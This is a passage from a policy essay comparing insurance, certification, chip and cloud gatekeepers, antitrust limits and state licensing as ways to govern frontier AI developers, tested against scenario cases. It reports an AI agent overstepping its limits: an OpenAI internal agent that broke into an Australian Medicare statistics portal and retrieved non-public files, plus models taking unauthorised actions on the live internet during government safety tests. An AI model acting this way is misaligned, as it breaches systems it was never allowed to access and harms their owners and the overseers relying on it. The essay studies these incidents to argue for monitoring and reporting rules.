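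The system still covers most ships. Gehrke puts the main clubs' share at about 87% of ocean-going tonnage. The worrying parallel for AI is that China could offer a developer chips, computing power and insurance that no Western gatekeeper controls.

### DNA made to order

Companies that make synthetic DNA could unknowingly sell somebody the parts of a virus. In 2006 a reporter from The Guardian had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat. Three years later, five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check the sequences and the customers. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that a company must show it can screen orders before it joins, but the consortium doesn't require another test afterwards.

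NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, estimates that members of the DNA screening scheme have about 80% of the market, so roughly one order in five probably goes unscreened. That coverage is impressive for a voluntary scheme, but a determined attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't check. The scheme also puts its members at a disadvantage. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning business away, while a competitor that skips it may win the order.

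The US government has tried to use its money to close this gap. A 2023 executive order made screening a condition of federal funding, and another order cancelled that in mid-2025, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). On 5 November 2026 the government brought back a similar rule, which requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The requirements phase in over 340 days.

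A supplier that wants those customers will have to screen. But in 王方's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), the biologist Kevin Esvelt points out that the policy covers only sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so an attacker could order shorter pieces from several suppliers and join them. It also leaves out privately funded customers and machines already in use. A Senate bill would instead have the Commerce Department require every gene-synthesis provider to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026).

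### Needing every gatekeeper or only one

These cases differ mainly in how many gatekeepers have to refuse before someone is shut out. A website needs a certificate that works in all the major browsers, so one browser maker's refusal can ruin a certificate company. A tanker needs only one insurer that its destination will accept, and a person ordering DNA needs only one willing supplier, so every such insurer or supplier would have to refuse.

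Suppose each of four gatekeepers independently has a 70% chance of refusing a dangerous developer. If the developer needs all four, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.3^4, or 99%. If it needs only one, the chance that all four refuse is 0.7^4, or 24%.

Most of the parties that could refuse to deal with an AI developer could do little to stop it by refusing alone, because it can train a model with just one willing chip supplier, one cloud company and one group of investors.

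### Who could do it for AI

| Gatekeeper | When a refusal would hurt | Developers it would mostly miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | When the developer needs more chips | Those with large stocks or another source of chips |
| Cloud companies | Within hours | Those with their own data centres |
| Lenders and shareholders | When cash runs low | Those with large reserves or founders who control the votes |
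| Large business customers | When contracts come up for renewal | Those that sell mainly to consumers |
| Government as a buyer | At the next purchase | Those with little government business |

**Chip makers.** Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else, but Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, so a refusal by Nvidia alone would slow Anthropic down without stopping it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes advanced chips for Nvidia and many of its rivals, would be harder to replace, but it may not know which developer will use a particular batch. Neither company can take back chips it has already sold, and a developer that already has 100,000 H100s could complete a training run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month.

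Nvidia also has strong reasons to keep selling. It earns money on every chip, it has invested in OpenAI, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

Cloud companies have the most immediate leverage, because they can cut off a model that people are already using. If a cloud company that handled a third of Anthropic's business stopped serving it, Anthropic would lose about $61 million a day, at its third-quarter rate, until it could move that business elsewhere. That is six times the FRONTIER Act's daily fine for defying an emergency order.

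*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut off those that break the rules. Cloud companies can't currently confirm that a developer has run a particular safety test, so a certifier would have to tell them. Heim and colleagues also want cloud companies to have legal obligations, so their proposal is more a way of enforcing public rules than a substitute for them.

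Cloud providers have severe conflicts of interest. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent computers to it. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025. If Google cut Anthropic off, it would lose money as an investor but might gain customers for its own competing models. Heim and colleagues want companies that supply their own computing power to follow the same rules as everyone else, but it is hard to imagine Google's cloud division switching off Google's best model unless the law required it.

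Lenders and investors could refuse to fund a developer that has no safety certificate. A bank, for example, could make the certificate a condition of a loan and demand early repayment if the certificate lapsed. This might work on a start-up that has to raise money every year, but Anthropic has enough cash to go a long time without new investors.

Shareholders profit when a developer releases a successful model, but large funds also own shares in many of the other companies that a catastrophe would damage. Suppose a pension fund has $1 billion in a developer and $50 billion in other companies. A disaster that cut the value of those other companies by 10% would cost the fund $5 billion, five times its whole stake in the developer. Such a fund has a good financial reason to want caution but limited power to insist on it, particularly at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, where founders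 control most of the votes.

**Large business customers.** A bank that spends $100 million a year on Anthropic's models provides about 0.15% of the company's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could easily afford to lose that bank, but losing a hundred such customers would hurt. Businesses already have reason to demand proof that a model is reliable and keeps their data safe. They have much less reason to pay for protection against epidemics, and the model they want most may be the one that most worries a certifier.

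**Government as a buyer.** In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. $200 million is little more than one day of Anthropic's recent revenue. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's revenue still grew rapidly afterward.

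The government was punishing Anthropic for being too restrictive, which is the opposite of what a safety gatekeeper should do. A government that wants powerful military AI has its own conflict of interest. But it could have far more influence if it required others to follow a safety rule, as the DNA policy does with researchers. Requiring federal contractors to use only certified models would affect a large part of American business.

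### Why gatekeepers can't simply agree to refuse

If a developer needs only one willing supplier, suppliers would have to refuse together to shut it out, which is risky under competition law. In the United States, a company deciding alone can usually choose its customers, although a monopolist has less freedom. Browser makers' joint forum sets common requirements for certificate companies, but DigiCert points out that the forum doesn't decide which companies to distrust. Each browser maker decides that separately. AI companies and insurers could do the same, but separate decisions are much less effective when one willing supplier is enough.

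A good purpose doesn't reliably protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. In 1978 it rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

Insurers are partly exempt from federal antitrust law, but the exemption doesn't extend to boycotts. In *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court allowed claims to proceed against American insurers and London reinsurers accused of jointly withholding cover to force changes in standard liability policies. An agreement among insurers to refuse to insure uncertified AI developers could look similar.

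Even the threat of a legal case can break up an alliance. The United Nations helped set up the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in 2021, and its members promised to cut the emissions associated with the businesses they insured. Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risks. In May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members questioning whether their commitments were legal. More than half of the roughly 30 members had left by the summer, and the alliance closed in 2024 without any court having ruled against it. The alliance had asked its members only to set targets, whereas under a rule for AI, insurers would have to turn away particular companies.

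The threats against the alliance came from state officials, so a promise by the US Justice Department not to sue would not be enough to protect a similar rule for AI. Congress would have to write a narrow exemption that:

- protects gatekeepers from federal, state and private antitrust claims;
- has a public body decide which developers have failed, using published criteria, so that competitors don't draw up the list;
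- covers refusals to deal but not agreements on prices or on who serves which customers;
- gives the developer notice, a quick hearing and a way to regain access.

The Defense Production Act is a partial model because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises. But foreign competition authorities would not have to honour an American exemption, so a London insurer or a European cloud company might still face a case at home.

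Congress could also order cloud companies to refuse uncertified developers. The companies would then not need an agreement with one another, and none would lose business to a less scrupulous rival. But if developers can't legally rent computers without a certificate, the certificate is close to being a licence.

### To whom the gatekeepers would answer

A government that shuts down a model can lose the next election. CSIS calls it uncomfortable to let insurers set safety standards, because they are not democratically accountable and need not consider the public interest beyond their own losses. It replies that legislation has often been politically impossible or out of date by the time it passed. This is a fair defence of letting insurers write security requirements, which a customer can negotiate or refuse, but it is less convincing when several gatekeepers together can shut a company down.

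Google was fairly open about Symantec, publishing its evidence and letting anyone comment on the plan. One website owner said that an earlier decision against another certificate company, StartCom, had destroyed the sites of innocent customers, including his own. Another commenter thought there was no other way to protect users. Neither had a vote, and the owner had nowhere to appeal. Google noted that Microsoft and Apple didn't publicly announce such decisions before carrying them out. Google had also launched its own certificate business in January 2017, so it was judging a competitor. Outsiders could at least check much of the evidence against Symantec, but evidence that a model can help build a weapon would have to stay largely secret.

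Private standards can also entrench the companies that help write them. CSIS cites America's fire codes as a success for insurers, who founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. At the association's 1980 meeting, companies that made steel electrical conduit brought in about 230 new members to vote against a competing plastic conduit. They won by four votes, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that they had no immunity from antitrust law. An AI standards body would be much easier to pack, because there are only about five frontier developers.

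Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to have little effect on competition, because it would apply only to customers with workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. That threshold would exempt universities and small businesses, but not a start-up about to challenge OpenAI or Google.

The DNA synthesis industry shows why established companies may sincerely want compulsory rules and also profit from them. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform screening standards would help prevent regulatory capture. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, treats capture as a risk that policymakers still have to manage. Both could be right, because a uniform rule stops careless companies from undercutting careful ones, but would give companies that already screen an advantage if it followed their methods too closely.

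An AI developer that was wrongly shut out could sue its gatekeepers for an illegal boycott, unless Congress had given them immunity. Such cases can take years, but a start-up with three months of cash would need a decision within weeks, from someone with no stake in its competitors.

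## Five cases that test the mechanisms together

The private mechanisms could make up for some of one another's weaknesses. In a combined system, records of chips, training runs and agents would show who is building what. Certifiers would test the models and judge how dangerous they are. Insurers would use those judgements to set premiums and conditions, and would refuse to cover the worst risks. Cloud companies, chip makers and large customers would refuse to deal with a developer that had no certificate or no insurance policy.

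This system could still work if the insurers failed, because a cloud company can act directly on a certifier's report. But it would fail if nobody outside the developer knew that a model existed. Certifiers wouldn't test the model, insurers wouldn't price its risk, cloud companies would see no reason to refuse service, and nobody would notice that anything had gone wrong. It would be just as damaging if a cloud company kept serving a developer that had failed its assessment, but that failure would be easy to see.

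Partial failures also compound. If records, certifiers and gatekeepers each independently work 80% of the time, all three work only 51% of the time. A licensing agency can fail at the same steps, because it also has to learn of a danger, judge it and act on it.

In the cases below, a developer needs a national agency's permission to train a frontier model, use it internally or release it. The agency can inspect developers and go to court to stop them, but it is short of specialists, as a real agency probably would be.

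### A dangerous model used only inside the company

The best real example began early on 19 June 2026, Australian time. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

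| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after a review of billions of test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
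| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

The damage was small. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and at least another 29 to tell the victim. The government was slow as well. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Albanese also wants to know why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

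A 72-hour reporting rule like New York's would have brought the news forward by about 26 days, to the middle of August. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had nothing to report because it hadn't looked. OpenAI now seems to accept this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past other people's security.

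The private mechanisms probably wouldn't have done much better. Chip records could show that OpenAI's computers were busy, but not that one agent had broken into a portal. A signed identifier might have put OpenAI's name in the portal's logs, but nobody at Services Australia was looking for a break-in. An insurer could require its client to report such incidents, but with no claim to pay, it would have little reason to pass the report on. An evaluator inside OpenAI with access to the agent's logs would have had the best chance of finding the breach early, but OpenAI didn't announce its outside assessors until November.

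Existing laws didn't help either. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches was voluntary and that they would welcome a legal duty to report them, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

California's 15-day reporting deadline shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). But the duty generally covers only incidents that caused harm. Legislators had narrowed some of the bill's categories in this way, according to the California Assembly analysis. California concluded that even the break-in at Hugging Face fell below its reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026).

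The licensing agency would at least have known that the model existed, because OpenAI would have needed permission to use it. But the agency might well have given that permission, since looking up health spending sounds harmless. The agency's own tests could also go wrong. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. The Institute said it had not told the models to avoid the internet.

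Using AI internally to fully automate AI research would be much more dangerous, and Ziosi and colleagues say California will have to prepare for it. A company could do this for months without releasing anything. California's *SB 53* already requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but these contain the developer's own assessment.

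Stopping the danger is fairly easy once somebody knows about it. The developer can shut the model down in minutes, a cloud company that rents computers to the developer can do it within hours, and an agency with a court order can do it within days. The law therefore mainly has to ensure that somebody finds out. At a minimum, it should require developers to monitor their internal agents and to report any unauthorised access to somebody else's system within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. Inspectors would also need the right to read the logs, because otherwise a developer could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

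The FRONTIER Act would provide some of this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists loss of control as a reportable incident even without an injury, and large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. Australia plans a regulator that could penalise companies for reporting late or refusing independent checks. It is also considering making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. The government doesn't expect to introduce the legislation until 2027.

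### A rich developer that refuses everything

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in cash buys no insurance, lets in no certifier and trains its models on 500,000 H100 chips in its own data centres. The chip maker would know what it had sold, and the electricity company would see a site drawing about 700 megawatts. But neither could tell whether the models were dangerous, and no certifier could tell them.

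The chip maker could refuse the next order, but the developer could complete a training run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about six days with the chips it already has. The refusal would start to hurt the developer only when rivals moved to faster chips, perhaps a year or two later. The electricity company could cut the developer off immediately, but American utilities generally have to serve customers who pay their bills. Large business customers could leave when their contracts ended, if they cared enough.

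A government could act much faster, because the company's buildings and executives are within its jurisdiction. Once officials had enough evidence, they could probably get a court order within days. The licensing agency wouldn't need evidence of danger if the developer had started training without permission.

But the government might not want to act. It may depend on this developer for military AI, or its leaders may be friendly with the company's. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, and could sue a developer of this size if it refused to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). But the fine is at most $1 million per violation per day, so a company with $100 billion could pay it for a single violation for about 270 years.

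Only the Secretary of Commerce could order the company to stop because of an imminent catastrophe. The July text would also bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so states could do little if the federal government did nothing. The new Under Secretary could also raise the bill's computing and spending thresholds, which a well-connected developer might lobby for.

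To close the gap, a law would have to make developers register large clusters of chips inside the United States, which the June text of the Chip Security Act exempts. It would also have to require an outside assessment and let a court stop the training if a developer refuses it. Private certifiers could still do most of the technical work. Somebody other than the Secretary should be able to ask the court for the order, in case the Secretary prefers not to.

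### Open weights from another country

A laboratory abroad publishes the weights of a model that can help an amateur make a virus. Everyone can see the release within minutes, but people outside the laboratory may not know about the danger until somebody tests for it. If testing takes three days and people download the model 2,000 times an hour, there will be 144,000 copies by the time testing ends.

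Hugging Face, if it hosts the model, could remove it within hours, and cloud companies could refuse to run it. This would inconvenience casual users, but anybody with a copy could upload it somewhere else or run it at home. The laboratory's insurer, if there is one, would have had to object before publication. DNA suppliers might do more good at this stage than anyone in the AI industry, because screening orders works no matter which model the customer used.

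The licensing agency can't deny a license to a laboratory that never applied for one. The FRONTIER Act would cover any company in "interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model, but a fine would have little effect on a company with no American assets. Officials could instead order American websites and cloud companies to remove the model. Such an order would probably face a legal challenge, because some American courts have treated computer code as protected speech.

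Australia's planned rules would require evaluation of open models, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. Australians could then learn sooner what a published model can do, but evaluation can't undo its release.

Only the laboratory's own government can reliably stop it from publishing. A US or Australian law would not change that, so governments would need to agree that each will require an outside test before a frontier developer publishes its weights. An agreement that left out one capable country would have much the same weakness as voluntary DNA screening.

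Without such an agreement, the best remaining option is to prepare for the release. Open models tend to gain abilities some time after closed ones, and defenders can use the delay. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) relayed a report in April that Anthropic's Mythos had identified 271 weaknesses that Mozilla fixed in a single release of its Firefox browser. An open model that matches Mythos later won't be able to exploit those weaknesses in an updated browser. Biological threats are harder to prepare for because immunizing people takes longer than updating a browser.

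### A danger found on a Friday evening

At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a certifier working inside a developer finds that a model already on sale gives serious help with biological weapons in one in ten million requests. Customers send ten million requests an hour, so each hour of delay leads, on average, to one more dangerous answer.

The quickest solution is to call the developer, which can withdraw the model or add a filter within minutes. Most developers would probably do something. But suppose the managers think the certifier is wrong and don't want to take their best product off the market for a weekend.

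The certifier could go public if its contract allows it, but this might alert attackers to the weakness while the model is still available. The insurer would need weeks to cancel the policy. The cloud company could cut the model off that evening, but it would be breaking a contract with one of its biggest customers on the word of a certifier it may never have dealt with. If the certifier turned out to be wrong, the cloud company could owe a lot of money, so it would probably wait for legal advice.

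The FRONTIER Act allows an IVO 72 hours to make a referral. An IVO that used all of them would contact the Secretary of Commerce at 6 p.m. on Monday, after about 72 dangerous answers. A good IVO would call immediately, and the Secretary could then issue a provisional order without the usual notice to the developer. But the referral is only a request that the Secretary consider an order.

Someone also has to read and act on warnings quickly, which good procedures on paper evidently don't guarantee. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and staff didn't begin to validate the warning until after the weekend. Services Australia had earlier agreed to ten recommendations from an audit by the national audit office (ANAO) of how it managed cyber incidents.

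A licence adds less here than in the other cases, because the agency has already approved the model. Its staff would know the model well, and they could perhaps suspend the licence without proving that a catastrophe was imminent. But they might be reluctant to admit a mistake, and the Federal Aviation Administration was slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX even after a fatal crash.

A better arrangement would let a licensed certifier impose a hold of up to 48 hours by itself. An official on call around the clock would confirm or lift the hold, and it would end automatically if nobody confirmed it. The law would have to protect cloud companies that obeyed the hold from breach-of-contract suits. Only the state can grant these powers, but the first decision would no longer depend on finding the right official on a Friday night.

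False alarms would be expensive but tolerable. For a model that brings in 10% of Anthropic's revenue, a 48-hour hold would cost about $37 million in sales at the third-quarter rate. A thousand such holds would cost $37 billion, so they would be worth it if one of them prevented a $100 billion disaster. This leaves out the harm to customers, which could be serious if hospitals relied on the model. The certifier should therefore be able to block only the dangerous use where the developer can separate it from other uses.

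### A loss that would bankrupt everyone

If a model causes $1 trillion of damage, everybody learns of the problem at once, too late to prevent it. Even if the developer paid $200 billion and private insurers paid $50 billion, the remaining $750 billion would fall to a government backstop or go unpaid. Weil warns that in some catastrophes the legal system might not function well enough to decide who owes what.

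The developer's own insurers could survive, because their policies have limits. A larger danger to the industry is silent cover in older policies. If thousands of businesses claimed under those policies at once, some insurers could fail and leave unrelated claims unpaid, including claims for house fires. Regulators could reduce this danger by requiring insurers to state clearly how much AI risk each policy covers.

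Before the disaster, nobody in the combined system has enough to lose, and officials at a licensing agency don't have much at stake either. American law generally protects the government from lawsuits over its regulators' judgements, so an official who approved the model might lose a job but wouldn't pay for the damage. The agency's advantage is that it can refuse a model without putting a price on the harm.

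Officials would therefore need at least the power to forbid training, internal use or release on evidence of danger, whether or not the developer could pay for the consequences. They could use a stop order if the danger gave some warning. If it gave none, they would have to require convincing evidence of safety before the developer went ahead, which is a licence. A licence would also fail if no test could detect the danger.

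### The six powers compared

The table below rates each institution against a frontier developer that would rather not comply. For the state licence, "held" means the agency would have the legal power to act, though it might still miss the danger or decide not to act.

| Power | Insurance | Certification | Traceability | Gatekeepers | State licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind developers who do not consent | Held only with legal backing: developers can go without cover | Held only with legal backing: developers can decline a test | Held only with legal backing: developers choose whether to record their training | Held only with legal backing: one willing supplier is enough | Held: a statute needs no consent |
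| Compel information | Held only with legal backing: an applicant can walk away | Held only with legal backing: the developer decides what testers see | Held for chip sales and rented computing, but not for what a model does | Held only with legal backing: the developer can switch supplier | Held: officials can demand records, if they know what to ask for |
| Stop an activity before harm | Held only with legal backing: a developer can carry on uninsured | Held only with legal backing: a developer can release a model that failed | Lacking: a record stops nothing by itself | Held over developers that rent computers, but not over those that own them | Held: the agency can refuse or suspend permission |
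| Impose a sanction larger than the gain | Held only with legal backing: losing optional cover costs too little | Held only with legal backing: losing an optional certificate costs too little | Lacking: records only help others to punish | Held only with legal backing: a joint refusal could break antitrust law | Held: through court orders and prison, since fines alone are too small |
| Prevent escape to a laxer authority | Held only with legal backing: brokers look for easier terms | Held only with legal backing: developers can choose a lenient certifier | Held only with legal backing: a compulsory registry could follow chips abroad | Held only with legal backing: a law would have to bind every supplier | Held inside the country, but not against a move abroad |
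| Act across borders | Held over developers that want the cover | Held over developers that agree to the test | Held for now: few companies make advanced chips | Held over users of American chips and clouds, but not Chinese ones | Lacking: it can't reach a foreign developer with no local staff or assets |
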